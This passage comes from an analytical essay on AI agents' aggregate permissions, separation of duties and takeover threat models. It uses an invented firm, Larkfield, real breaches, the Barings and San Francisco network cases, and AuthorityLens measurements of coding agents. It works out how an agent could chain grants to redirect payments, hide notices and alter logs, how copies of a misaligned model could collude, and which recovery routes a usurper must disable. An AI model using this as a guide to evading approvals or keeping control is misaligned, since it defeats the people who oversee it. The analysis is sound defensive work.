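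Microsoft also says that defenders can detect this activity only by comparing the email system's records with the HR system's. Microsoft sells software that makes this comparison, but the claim is reasonable. A new mail-sorting rule is unremarkable in a mailbox log, as is a new bank account in a payroll log, but the two together on one day are suspicious. If HR and email administrators each review only their own logs, they could easily miss the connection.

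From March 2025 onward, Microsoft observed 11 compromised accounts at three universities. The thieves used them to send deceptive messages to nearly 6,000 email addresses at 25 universities. At one organization, 500 people received a message about exposure to an illness, and only about 10% reported it as suspicious. Microsoft did not say how much money the thieves stole or how many salaries they diverted, so the case is better evidence of how the fraud worked than of how much damage it did.

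A group that got into both the email and HR systems of several universities gained little. Each account gave the thieves one person's salary and a trusted address from which to deceive more people, and taking over more accounts brought no other kind of gain. Microsoft doesn't report that they could edit other employees' records, spend a university's money or influence its decisions. This is probably mainly because each stolen account had an ordinary employee's access, which covers only that employee's own profile.

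Larkfield's agent has almost the opposite access. It can edit every employee's department but nobody's pay. The thefts therefore can't show how far access to the whole HR system would reach. They are also weak evidence about intruders with other aims, because these thieves only wanted money.

A second group used the same link but approached HR staff as well as HR software. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes how thieves emailed HR from the real addresses of employees in Canada to ask about changing where the employees' pay went. A mailbox rule hid HR's replies from the employee. Help Net Security's *Poisoned “Office 365” search results lead to stolen paychecks* (2026) points out that HR has no reason to suspect a request that comes from the employee's real address. In the one theft that Microsoft details, however, HR staff only replied with instructions for making the change,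 and the thief then made it in Workday as the employee.

A theft at a medical institution in late 2025 also involved the help desk. The Russian technology outlet CNews, in *Хакеры научились незаметно воровать зарплату сотрудников компаний* (2026), relays an investigation by the security firm Binary Defense. An intruder with access to a shared mailbox learned enough from it to impersonate a doctor, and the help desk reset the doctor's password and second factor over the phone. The intruder then redirected the doctor's salary. The attack went through email, the help desk and the payroll system, but it diverted only one salary. *Payroll Fraud* (Apostol, 2026) describes thefts through help-desk resets as a new trend.

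Universities have started to break the link. Penn State's *Workday enhancements to safeguard employee data will be implemented on July 13* (2026) says that employees must confirm their existing bank information before they can replace it and must pass an extra authentication step. Both measures require something that an intruder with a stolen session may not have. The first would be much weaker against anyone with permission to read the existing information. If Larkfield protected its supplier records in the same way, for example, its agent could read the old account number in the record itself.

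### Keys in support tickets

Support tickets can give access to other systems without anyone's approval. In August 2025, intruders used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies place on their websites and connect to other software, often Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. The breach affected more than 700 companies, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach*.

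Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, was one of them. According to Cloudflare (2025), the intruders spent several days learning how its support system was organized, then copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in their requests, but some had done so while explaining a problem. Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own service in the stolen text. It replaced all of them, saw no suspicious activity connected with them and found no intrusion into its other systems.

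Like Cloudflare, some other affected companies found passwords and keys in their support data, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm MWE. SecurityWeek reports that the intruders searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud service keys, which Google's investigators thought were the main target.

The intruders had reached the tickets through a similar series of steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* traces the thefts to a GitHub account belonging to Salesloft, the company behind Drift. The intruders then got into Drift's cloud servers, which held the tokens for its customers' connections. They used the tokens to open the customers' support records, which contained keys to more systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, add that the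 intruders also obtained tokens for Drift's email connection, and MWE reports that the intruders used stolen credentials to get into a small number of mailboxes.

It is less clear how often the keys in the tickets gave the thieves access to other systems. In November 2025 a similar breach occurred at Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce, and Google counted more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce installations. Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift thefts, and a member of the criminal group claimed to have used secrets from those thefts to break into it, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*. CyberScoop reports that Gainsight did not say how the intruders got its tokens. The criminal's claim is weak evidence, but the route is plausible, and Cloudflare closed the same kind of route for itself when it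 replaced its 104 tokens.

Ticket software that includes an AI agent adds a more direct route into other systems. ServiceNow, whose platform many companies use for tickets, had a flaw in its Virtual Agent that would have let an outsider with only an employee's email address act as that employee, according to TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*. ServiceNow fixed it, and TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. Because companies had connected the agent to many other workflows, the flaw could have affected much more than ticketing.

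### What Larkfield's grants add up to

Microsoft recommends tools that analyze an agent's aggregate permissions, and the closure procedure does this for Larkfield. The calculation is an illustration, because the company and its rules are both invented. It begins with the permissions in the five grants and applies nine rules until nothing new appears:

1. Being able to read two systems allows the agent to match up their records.
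2. A request, which the agent can make in the ticket system or by email, becomes an approved ticket if the agent also has the right to approve it.
3. With an approved ticket and the right to edit supplier records, the agent can change a supplier's bank details.
4. With an approved ticket and the right to change servers, it can alter a server's settings.
5. The right to edit HR records lets it change which systems an employee can use.
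6. The right to edit HR records and a way of making requests let it choose which manager decides a request.
7. The right to make some change and the right to file messages let it hide the notice of that change.
8. Once a supplier's bank details have changed, the clerk's ordinary release of payments sends that supplier's money to an account of the agent's choice.
9. Control over server settings includes control over what the server's logs record.

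Rules 5 and 9 each start from a single ability, but they belong in the calculation because the agent acts in one system and the effect appears in another.

The calculation covers three settings. In the read-only setting, the agent has only the permissions in the "may read" column of Larkfield's table. In the second setting, it also has write access, and requests on the routine list need no approval from anyone else. This is how the company works now, because the agent can approve those requests itself. In the third setting, the agent can still write, but people must approve every routine request and every HR change. The agent can't choose these people, change their access or file their mail.

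| Setting | Abilities gained | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 1 | Matched records |
| Write access without approvals by others | 9 | Matched records, approved tickets, changes to staff access, choice of the deciding manager, hidden notices, supplier bank details, server settings, supplier payments, log contents |
| Write access with approvals by people outside the agent's reach | 2 | Matched records, hidden notices |

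In the second setting, the first five abilities appear in round 1. The approved tickets add the supplier details and server settings in round 2, and those add the payments and logs in round 3. Round 4 adds nothing. None of the five grants allows the agent to send money, yet by round 3 it can redirect payments that Larkfield owes.

Removing the agent's right to approve routine requests would shrink the closure more than any other single change, from nine abilities to four. It would eliminate the approved tickets and everything that depended on them, including the redirected payments. Removing any one of the rights to edit HR records, edit supplier records or change servers would leave seven abilities. Removing the right to file messages would leave eight. Removing the right to open tickets would not shrink the closure, since the agent could make the same requests by email.

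Two of the four remaining abilities come from HR. The agent could still change which systems an employee can use and choose which manager decides a request. Larkfield might believe that people controlled approvals when the agent could choose which people approved. Requiring a person's approval for HR changes as well leaves only the two abilities in the last row of the table.

Counting abilities is a crude measure of power because it gives hiding a notice the same weight as redirecting a supplier's money. The totals would also change if an analyst divided the rules more finely. The choice of which permission to remove depends less on how abilities are counted, because both of the agent's routes to important changes, through finance and through the servers, require an approved ticket.

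The calculation also assumes that the clerk will always release a payment that matches an invoice, and that the new approvers will always refuse what they should. In practice, clerks sometimes notice a suspicious payment, and approvers sometimes miss a request they should refuse. Help Net Security recommends that payroll staff confirm bank changes by phone or in person. If Larkfield's clerk did the same with suppliers, using a phone number that the agent could not edit, the agent would probably be unable to redirect payments in the second setting, even with the same permissions.

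The read-only figure holds only if nothing the agent can read contains a working credential. After Cloudflare's experience, no company should assume that about its support tickets without searching them. One valid password in an old ticket would give the agent whatever that account can do, and the rules would then apply to this larger list of access rights. If the password belonged to someone who approves routine requests, an agent that started with only read access could create approved tickets. The same would be true if Larkfield let people reset a password with only access to their mailbox, because the agent can read all the mailboxes.

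Under these rules, the third premise holds for Larkfield today. The agent can reach supplier payments, server settings and every employee's access, and a company can't run for long if it loses any one of these. The premise would fail if people outside the agent's reach made the approvals and no credentials were left where the agent could find them. Even now, the closure does not include wages, dismissals or the release of payments to the bank.

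The backups are also beyond the agent's reach in all three settings, because Larkfield's engineers, for other reasons, keep them on separate machines with a separate administrator. If the ordinary server settings had also covered those machines, the agent would have gained a tenth ability in round 3 of the second setting, power over the copies Larkfield would use to repair the damage. Cloudflare benefited from a similar separation. The intruders deleted the record of their export job, but investigators reconstructed the theft from other logs.

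## Separation of duties when one agent fills several roles

Larkfield's agent gained two abilities instead of nine when people outside its reach had to approve its requests and HR changes. This is separation of duties, the rule that a sensitive task must require two or more independent parties. Banks and armies used it long before they had computers, sometimes calling it "the two-man rule". Independence is fairly easy to judge when the parties are two people in different departments, but harder when one agent does the work of both departments or when two agents are copies of each other.

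### What the rule is for

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri's *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* traces the idea's first appearance in computer security to the 1970s. In 1973 the computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can defeat a lock that needs two keys.

Clark and Wilson (1987), comparing commercial with military security, treated separation of duties as central to keeping company records correct. Software can check that records agree with one another, for instance that an invoice matches an order, but it can't check that the goods are in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson therefore wanted companies to divide each task into parts and give each part to a different person. A second person could then refuse to go along with a fraud, or notice a false entry because they had seen the goods or dealt with the supplier.

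Their example is buying goods, which takes four steps: placing the order, matching the invoice to the order, checking that the goods have arrived, and authorizing payment. Using a different person for every step would be safest, but a small firm might find that too restrictive. The firm could let whoever places an order also record the invoice, as long as at least three people take part and nobody both orders goods and authorizes payment for them.

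Li and colleagues express such requirements as a k-of-n rule. For a task that needs n permissions, the company chooses a number k between 2 and n, and no group of fewer than k users may hold all n permissions between them. The purchasing example needs two such rules. One requires at least three users for the four permissions, and the other at least two for the pair of permissions to order and to authorize payment.

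Li and colleagues illustrate the rules with three employees:

| Employee | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | Check goods; authorize payment |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | Record invoices; place orders |
| Carl | Engineering | Place orders |

Nobody can both order and authorize payment, so the firm follows the second rule. It breaks the first because Alice and Bob hold all four permissions between them. The firm could fix this by moving the warehouse role from Alice to Carl. Every pair would then lack a permission: Alice and Bob could not check goods, Alice and Carl could not record invoices, and Bob and Carl could not authorize payment.

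### Static and history-based separation

A static rule about who holds which permissions can miss conflicts that arise over time. Suppose the firm withdraws Bob's right to place orders and then gives him the right to authorize payments. He has never held both rights at once, but he can now authorize payment for an order he placed last week.

History-based separation closes this gap by recording who performed each step of a purchase and blocking that person from performing a conflicting step on the same purchase. An employee can then hold every permission in the firm and still be unable to complete a purchase alone. Nash and Poland described such a policy from commercial practice. They found that companies could implement it efficiently, but that mechanisms built to the US government's security criteria could not enforce it by themselves.

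The history-based version looks attractive for an agent with many grants. Larkfield could let its agent open and approve requests, but block it from approving any it had opened. This would work only if the history recorded the agent as the requester. If the agent emailed a request from the shared accounts address and the software recorded the accounts department as the requester, the agent could approve its own request without breaking the rule.

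Some products offer a much weaker control under a similar name. In the NIST standard for roles, "dynamic separation of duty" stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same sign-in session. Li and colleagues point out that a user can do half the task in one role, sign out, then sign in with the other role and finish. They regard the control as a way to limit the permissions in use at any moment. It would do little to stop an agent that opens a new session for every task.

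### Why checking the rule can be slow

As with leaks of rights, a breach of a k-of-n rule is easier to prove than compliance. Finding one group of k − 1 users who together hold all n permissions proves a breach, but proving compliance requires showing that no such group exists.

Li and colleagues show that this check is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses a well-known hard problem called set covering, which asks whether B of the sets in a collection together contain every item on a list. In the proof, each item represents a permission, each set represents a user, and k is B + 1. The users then break the k-of-n rule exactly when B of the sets cover the list. A fast check of the rule would therefore also solve set covering quickly.

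Checking a rule gets harder as k grows. In a company with 400 account holders, an auditor checking a rule with k = 2 examines 400 users one at a time. With k = 3 there are 79,800 pairs to examine, and with k = 6 there are about 83 billion groups of five. Most business rules require two or three people, so a computer can check them quickly. This obstacle is less serious than the one Harrison and colleagues found, because a program can always find the answer eventually.

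As a shortcut, companies often restrict which roles one person may combine. In the purchasing example, the firm could bar anyone from holding more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles, and bar anyone in Finance from holding Engineering or Quality. These restrictions enforce both rules, and software can check them one user at a time. Deciding whether a set of restrictions enforces a rule is again hard in general, even when the rule requires only two people. The shortcut also fails completely if one role contains every permission the task needs. A company creates such a role when it puts all of an agent's grants into a single role called "AI agent".

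The first check takes moments for an agent with many grants, because it only tests whether the agent alone holds every permission for the task. Listing the permissions takes more care, because Li and colleagues assume that holding some permissions never leads to holding another, and real systems often violate this assumption. The agent that could approve its own entry into the Payments group would have passed the check at first and failed it as soon as it joined. An auditor should therefore apply the rule to the agent's closure.

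Even then, the rule covers only who holds permissions, not how they use them. Sending a Larkfield supplier's money to a different account takes four permissions: to request the change, approve it, edit the supplier's record and release the payment. The agent holds the first three and a clerk holds the fourth, so Larkfield satisfies the rule with k = 2 because nobody holds all four. But the agent can still redirect the money, because the clerk releases payments without checking the account number. Setting k at 3 would expose the problem, since the agent and the clerk together hold all four permissions. Larkfield could also keep k at 2 and have the clerk check the account number before releasing the payment.

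### Two jobs at Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of losses at its futures-trading subsidiary in Singapore. The Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), remains one of the clearest accounts of what can happen when one person holds two jobs that are meant to check each other.

Nick Leeson was the subsidiary's general manager and head trader. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the inquiry, Barings authorized him to exploit price differences between the futures exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. His managers thought this carried little risk because it did not involve betting on which way prices would move. For about two and a half years he made such bets anyway, on Japanese shares and government bonds.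 By early 1995 he needed share prices to rise, bond prices to fall and the share market to stay calm, but from mid-January share prices fell, at times sharply.

A trading firm normally separates its front office, which makes the trades, from its back office, which processes the paperwork. Leeson controlled both, so he could trade without permission and then change the number and details of the transactions his managers saw. He put the losses in secret accounts.

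He also needed money to keep the positions open, and most of it came from London. According to the finance minister's account in Hansard (1995), the record of British parliamentary proceedings, London sent the money without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades. Managers generally believed that the subsidiary was lending the money to clients. They did not ask why clients had apparently borrowed more than £300 million while putting up only about £31 million as security.

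The losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, though the draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million. The losses had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed, and most of them came in the last two weeks. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts the group's recorded capital at about £350 million in late 1994, so the bank might have survived if its managers had discovered the losses then.

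In 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up responsibility for the back office, but the bank did not act on this. Its outside auditor in Singapore thought the subsidiary's controls were satisfactory, which the minister found hard to reconcile with the lack of separation between duties. The inquiry called clear segregation of duties fundamental to any effective control system.

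Separation alone might not have saved the bank, however. The inquiry found a nearly total failure of risk management. Nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994, and his reported profits were implausibly high for trading that supposedly carried no risk. Managers in London could have exposed him by examining his requests for money, no matter who ran the back office. The inquiry could not establish whether he had acted alone, because legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore. If a colleague was helping him, an independent back office might also have failed to stop him.

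Combining the two functions let Leeson destroy Barings but did not give him control of it. He could not choose the bank's directors or decide what its other businesses did. He could get managers in London to send money only while they misunderstood what it was for. Once the losses came to light, he could not keep his position. Administrators took charge, and the Dutch group ING bought the bank.

The case does show that the most suspect combinations are those like Leeson's, which let him both act and write the record of what he had done. Larkfield's agent can do both on the company's servers. If Larkfield can split up only a few permissions, it should start by sending the logs to a machine that the agent can't change.

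### Counting the parties an AI system needs

An organization chart could have shown Barings' managers that Leeson held both jobs, but the settings of agent software may not show how many parties an action really needs. *AuthorityLens*, which appeared in September 2026, measures this for three agents that write and run software: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the agent's project folder or reading a file of credentials. They then tested 13 configurations (three of Codex, two of OpenCode and eight of Gemini CLI). For each outcome, they looked for the minimal sufficient coalitions, like the case handler and reviewer in their bank example.

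They derive three measures from these groups:

- System Authority is the share of the 599 outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- Authority Separation is the average number of parties that an achievable outcome needs, counting the smallest group that is enough.
- Principal Authority is the power of one party. The party scores 1 for an outcome that it can bring about alone, 1/2 if the smallest group that needs it has two members, 1/3 if that group has three, and so on. It scores 0 if it can't contribute. The measure is the average score over all 599 outcomes.

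Codex has two approval modes, one in which a human user reviews certain actions and one in which a language model does. In both modes, the system could achieve 597 of the outcomes. The agent could achieve 318 of them alone, and the other 279 needed the agent and the reviewer together. Authority Separation is therefore (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or 1.467. The agent's score is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764.

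In Codex's Full Access mode, the agent could bring about all 599 outcomes by itself. Switching to this mode from an approval mode added only two outcomes, but 279 outcomes no longer required a second party. A company that compared the modes only by which outcomes were possible would see almost no difference.

The table gives the results for the main configurations. In Gemini CLI, "model review" means a language model checks actions in addition to any confirmation by the user. Yolo is Google's name for a mode that rarely asks the user anything.

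| Configuration | Achievable outcomes, of 599 | Average parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, either approval mode | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

The measure counts a model reviewer as a full party, so the separation scores in the table call for caution. In Gemini's Default mode, a person has to confirm 473 of the 552 achievable outcomes. In Yolo mode with model review, a person has to confirm only seven, but the configuration scores higher for separation because the model reviewer takes part in nearly every action. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer separately, however independent or diligent it is. They also note that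 people approve most of the permission prompts they see, so a human reviewer may be less of a check than the figures suggest.

### When another agent adds no check

Chen and colleagues distinguish between two effects of adding an agent. Authority separation means that the outcome can't happen unless the new agent takes part. Authority replication means that the new agent can bring about the outcome alone, as the first agent already could. For example, a firm replicates authority if it gives a second employee a key to the safe. If it instead fits a second lock and gives that employee the only key to it, the firm still has two key holders, but it has separated authority because both must take part to open the safe.

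The coding agents offer several examples of replication. Codex can create further agents, and those that inherit the first agent's permissions and approval settings have the same score, 0.764 in the approval modes and 1.000 under Full Access. The original agent loses no power and needs no additional consent, however many it creates. OpenCode's helpers have different job descriptions, but one called Explore, which is supposed to look through code, could bring about all 537 outcomes that the main agent could. In Gemini CLI, by contrast, a helper called Investigator scored only 0.115 without model review, because it could read files but do little else.

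A reviewer may also be able to act alone. The language model that reviews actions in Codex works as a check on the 279 outcomes that need both it and the main agent, but it could bring about 134 others without the main agent. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by removing one agent at a time and seeing whether the others could still complete the task.

These results describe what particular versions of the products allow, not how often anyone uses those powers. The average also gives every outcome equal weight, however harmful. If Chen and colleagues missed a way to bring about an outcome, the true number of parties it needs can only be lower than they reported. The main limit is that they tested coding agents. Most of their outcomes concern files, servers, networks and software, and they did not test an agent with separate HR, finance and email grants. The difference between replication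 and separation also applies to office agents, but they did not measure what share of office tasks really need two parties.

### Whether two agents on one model are two parties

Suppose Larkfield replaces its single agent with five, one for each function. Each has its own account, instructions and log, but all five run on the same language model. The ticketing agent would then have to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, and the finance agent would have to edit the record. This counts as separation under the measure in *AuthorityLens*, because neither agent can make the change alone. Whether it protects Larkfield depends on how likely both agents are to fail on the same request.

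If the first agent makes a harmful request with probability p, and the second approves such a request with probability q, the chance of harm is p × q. If both are 5%, a figure chosen for illustration, harm occurs in one case in 400. If the two agents share a model's weaknesses and this raises q to 80%, harm occurs in one case in 25, and the second agent blocks only a fifth of harmful requests.

Testing could easily underestimate q. If Larkfield tested its approving agent on bad requests invented by its staff, it would learn how the agent handles other people's mistakes, but it needs to know how the agent handles bad requests that the same model would make and consider reasonable.

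How well a second agent checks the first depends on which of Needham's three dangers is involved. The second agent is a useful check against accidents, because it is unlikely to repeat a chance slip by the first. A misunderstanding built into the model, such as a wrong idea of what counts as a valid invoice, would probably affect both. Deception, such as hidden instructions in an invoice, could fool both agents if both read the invoice. If the second agent sees only the supplier's number and the proposed account, the hidden text can't reach it directly.

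Sharing a model matters most for breaches of trust. When a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, anyone they approach may report them. Agents with the same model might have the same aims from the start. If training has left the model misaligned, using a second copy as the approver does not add a party with different aims. The copies might not even need to discuss a plan if each could predict what the other would do.

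People collude too, so human approvers should not be assumed to be fully independent. Recent reports from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, based on cases its members investigated, found that roughly half of workplace frauds involve more than one person and that these frauds tend to cause larger losses. The figures cover only discovered frauds and don't measure how often employees refuse to join one. They show that separating duties among people makes fraud harder but not rare. Copies of a misaligned model could be worse, because some human frauds are stopped when a person refuses to take part, and the copies might never refuse.

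Separate agents can also influence one another by communicating. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* uses an influence graph that treats any direct channel between two agents as possible influence in both directions, since even a reply to a delegated task can contain instructions. Larkfield's five agents would also have many indirect channels, including tickets, emails and the comment fields in supplier records. Keeping agents apart may be harder than it looks, since METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated.

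Separate accounts still offer some protection, whatever model the agents use. An intruder who steals the finance agent's credential can edit supplier records but can't approve the tickets, and a software fault in one agent's connection doesn't give it the other's permissions. Separate instructions may also help, because an agent told to look for reasons to refuse can respond differently from one told to get the work done, even if both use the same model. It's less clear how much this helps against a misaligned model, which might ignore its instructions. Separate logs let a person compare what each agent did, if neither agent can edit them, but they don't prevent anything by themselves.

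Using another developer's model for the approving agent would probably reduce the shared weaknesses, though some may remain because developers train on much of the same text. Giving the approver its own source of information may matter more. If both agents read the same supplier record, the approver can't independently check whether the record is true, and Clark and Wilson wanted a second person partly to provide that check. An approver that also received confirmation from the supplier, through a channel the first agent couldn't access, could catch a false record that looked normal.

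A cautious auditor can handle the uncertainty by counting the parties twice. For stolen credentials and chance mistakes, the auditor counts each account as a party. For misalignment and shared misunderstandings, the auditor counts all agents on one model as a single party. With five agents at Larkfield, redirecting a supplier's payment would take three parties on the first count: the ticketing agent, the finance agent and the clerk. On the second count it would take two, the model and the clerk, who doesn't check the account number. If a sixth agent on the same model approved supplier changes in place of the ticketing agent, the first count would rise to four and the second would stay at two.

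## Disruption, operational control and control that lasts

An agent that can redirect Larkfield's payments, alter its servers and change which systems each employee can use has a lot of power over the company. The fourth premise is the stronger claim that this power amounts to control of the organization. People use "taken over" for anything from copying a company's customer list to running the company, so it is easy to mistake evidence of a mild outcome for evidence of a serious one.

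### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What it means | What it requires | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Taking information or money | Access for long enough to copy or move it | The data or money is in the wrong hands, and the organization still makes its own decisions |
| Disruption | Stopping or damaging the organization's work without directing it | Power over something the work depends on | Work stops or gets worse, but doesn't turn to a new purpose |
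| Operational control | Deciding what the organization's systems do from day to day | The ability to make changes that take effect, and enough knowledge to keep the systems working | The systems repeatedly do what the holder chooses |
| Organization-wide control | Setting what the organization as a whole does, and keeping that power when its people object | The compliance of people as well as systems | People try to take the power back and fail, and the organization goes on doing what the holder wants |

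Redirecting a supplier's payment is probably the most alarming ability in the Larkfield agent's closure, but it is theft rather than control. The agent needs three rounds of combining permissions to do it, and it would gain some of Larkfield's money but no control over the rest. It could use its power over server settings for disruption or for operational control. Disruption is much easier because stopping a warehouse doesn't require knowing how to run one.

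Operational control isn't in itself a sign of wrongdoing, since every network administrator has some with the employer's approval. Evidence of organization-wide control is harder to get, because it requires someone to object to the agent's instructions. Until that happens, staff who follow the instructions may only be doing what they would have done anyway.

The four outcomes are not successive stages. A majority shareholder may control a company without being able to log in to any of its computers, and a thief can empty an account without affecting anything else. Someone who has achieved the first three outcomes may therefore be no closer to the fourth.

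### San Francisco's network, 2008

In 2005 San Francisco assigned its principal network engineer, Terry Childs, to build and run a new fibre-optic network. The network gave city departments email, databases and internet access, and by July 2008 more than 65 departments were on it. Childs became the only person who could administer it, according to the California Court of Appeal in *P. v. Childs* (2013).

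At first Childs and his assistant both had the password. When the assistant returned from another assignment in the spring of 2007, the password had changed and the backup copies of the network's settings were missing from a shared server. Childs refused to give him the new password. In early 2008 their manager told Childs to share it with the assistant, and then with the manager himself. Childs refused both times. He had also stored the main devices' settings only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so restarting a device to get around the password would have erased them.

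The manager had already passed up a chance to get the passwords. When Childs took long periods of leave, he gave the manager a sealed envelope that he said contained them. The manager returned it unopened to prove that he hadn't used the passwords.

By then Childs had operational control of the network. He decided how it worked and who could administer it, and he could enter it from outside without leaving a record. He ignored direct instructions for about five months. But nothing in the court's account suggests that he could decide what the police investigated or how any department spent its budget. His control of the network also didn't stop the city from reassigning him in July 2008. Two months earlier, with layoffs possible, he had told a coworker that he had "the keys to the kingdom". He later said he had been joking, while the prosecution argued that he wanted sole access for job security.

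On 9 July managers told Childs about the reassignment and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that didn't work. The city suspended him, and police arrested him on 12 July. The lockout lasted 12 days, as ABA Journal's *Password-hoarding computer engineer was properly convicted, appeals court says* also reports. It ended on 21 July, when Childs, through his lawyer, gave the passwords and backup settings to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

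The network never went down during those 12 days, but the city couldn't diagnose faults or change settings. It had to postpone connecting two departments, and it put off maintenance on the data centre's power supply for fear of losing the network's settings. The city could suspend Childs in a day but couldn't replace him as the network's administrator.

Childs couldn't do much with the network either. City staff disconnected the remote-access equipment they found in his laboratory, and by 11 July they had installed devices to detect intrusions. Once people objected, he could no longer run the network himself, and his operational control was reduced to keeping others from running it.

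That is disruption, and a jury convicted Childs of it although no department had lost service. California's first computer-crime statute, from 1979, covered using a computer system for fraud or theft, and altering or damaging one. A 1987 revision made disrupting or denying computer services a separate offence, one that doesn't require unauthorized access, unlike several of the others. Childs argued that the law was meant for hackers, not employees, but the California Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. He was sentenced to four years in prison and ordered to repay nearly $1.5 million.

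San Francisco could have recovered the network without Childs's help, but he had made recovery expensive and risky. An expert estimated that rebuilding the settings would cost $300,000, and the work might have disrupted the network for days. The city instead spent $220,000 in staff time trying to regain access and paid outside consultants $646,000 to evaluate the network.

Sixty-five departments depended on a system that only Childs could change, but this gave him no discernible power over what they did. He apparently wanted to keep his job and his network, so his case is weak evidence about what someone with larger aims could do. The police could also arrest him, which they can't do to an AI agent.

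### Marks and Spencer, 2025

The intruders who attacked the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) had no legitimate position in the company. The chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the intruders got in on 17 April 2025 by impersonating someone whose details they had, and that a third party was involved (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *UK economic security*, 2025). According to Reuters' *After 46-day cyberattack pause, M&S resumes online orders* (2025), they tricked employees of a contractor.

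M&S noticed the intrusion on 19 April and held its first crisis meeting at ten that night. It stopped taking online clothing and home orders on 25 April and started again on 10 June, 46 days later. Customers could not order online and collect in a shop again until August, according to M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025).

The company forecast that the attack would cost it about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and savings. The accounts published a year later roughly fit that forecast. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) put adjusted profit before tax at £671.4 million, about £210 million less than the year before, even after £100 million from insurers. The adjusted profit excludes another £131.3 million in costs related to the attack. Taxes and other costs also rose, so the attack doesn't account for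 the whole fall.

Besides causing disruption, the intruders stole customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and order histories, but no financial details, according to Sharecast News' *M&S profits slump 25% after cyber attack hits sales* (2026).

M&S caused part of the stoppage itself. Its corporate affairs director told MPs that the company had chosen to take systems down, and that more than half were unaffected at the height of the attack. M&S has an interest in presenting the stoppage as its own decision, but the decision makes sense. Switching systems off meant the company couldn't use them for a while, but it also removed whatever control the intruders had gained. The 46 days therefore show how much disruption the attack caused, not how long anyone else ran M&S's systems.

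The company could do this because its shops stayed open and its staff could order and allocate stock by hand. Its general counsel advised other companies to be able to run on pen and paper. Norman contrasted retailers with banks, which can't risk failing and so pay for several layers of backup systems. A company whose staff had forgotten how to work without its software, or without its agent, would find it much harder to switch either off.

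Throughout the attack, M&S's own managers kept making its decisions, and nothing the company has published suggests that the intruders chose its products, prices or directors. The managers put the operations director in charge of recovery, temporarily removed outside suppliers' access to systems, and decided that no employee would deal with the attackers directly. In the same half-year they announced a £340 million investment in a food distribution centre. Norman said the attack wouldn't change the company's strategy, and the board later raised the annual dividend by 16.7%.

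The attackers may have influenced one decision, which was whether to pay a ransom. M&S refused to tell MPs whether it had paid. Extortion turns disruption into influence over an organization's decisions, but that influence is narrow and weakens once the attacker has carried out the threat. Norman pointed out that a company whose systems have already been compromised must rebuild them whether it pays or not. The attackers might still have had stolen data to bargain with. An agent inside a company could repeatedly threaten new disruption, but each threat would give the company another reason to find and remove it.

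### Recovery routes

San Francisco got its network back from the man who had locked it, and M&S rebuilt its systems. To keep control, a usurper has to prevent every such recovery. A recovery route is a group of people or institutions that can take control back by acting together. The group is a minimal sufficient coalition, meaning that it can't succeed if any member is missing. An organization usually has several recovery routes and needs only one of them to work.

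Suppose Larkfield rents most of its servers from a cloud provider and has these four routes. A real company's routes would be messier than these illustrative ones.

| Route | Members (the route needs both) | What they could do together |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The board; the bank | Confirm who may spend the company's money, and pay for new systems |
| Servers | The cloud provider; the employee who holds the contract | Return the rented servers to Larkfield's control |
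| Backups | An engineer with an emergency credential kept offline; the backup administrator | Rebuild the systems from separate copies |
| Law | A court; the company registry | Settle who the directors are, and put it on public record |

In symbols, Larkfield can recover if

(board ∧ bank) ∨ (provider ∧ contract holder) ∨ (engineer ∧ backup administrator) ∨ (court ∧ registry),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A usurper has to make every bracket false, which means disabling at least one member of each. With eight different members, that takes at least four of them, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose one from each route. If the usurper disables any three members, at least one route stays open. The burden is lopsided, because Larkfield needs only two members who are willing and able to act, provided they belong to the same route.

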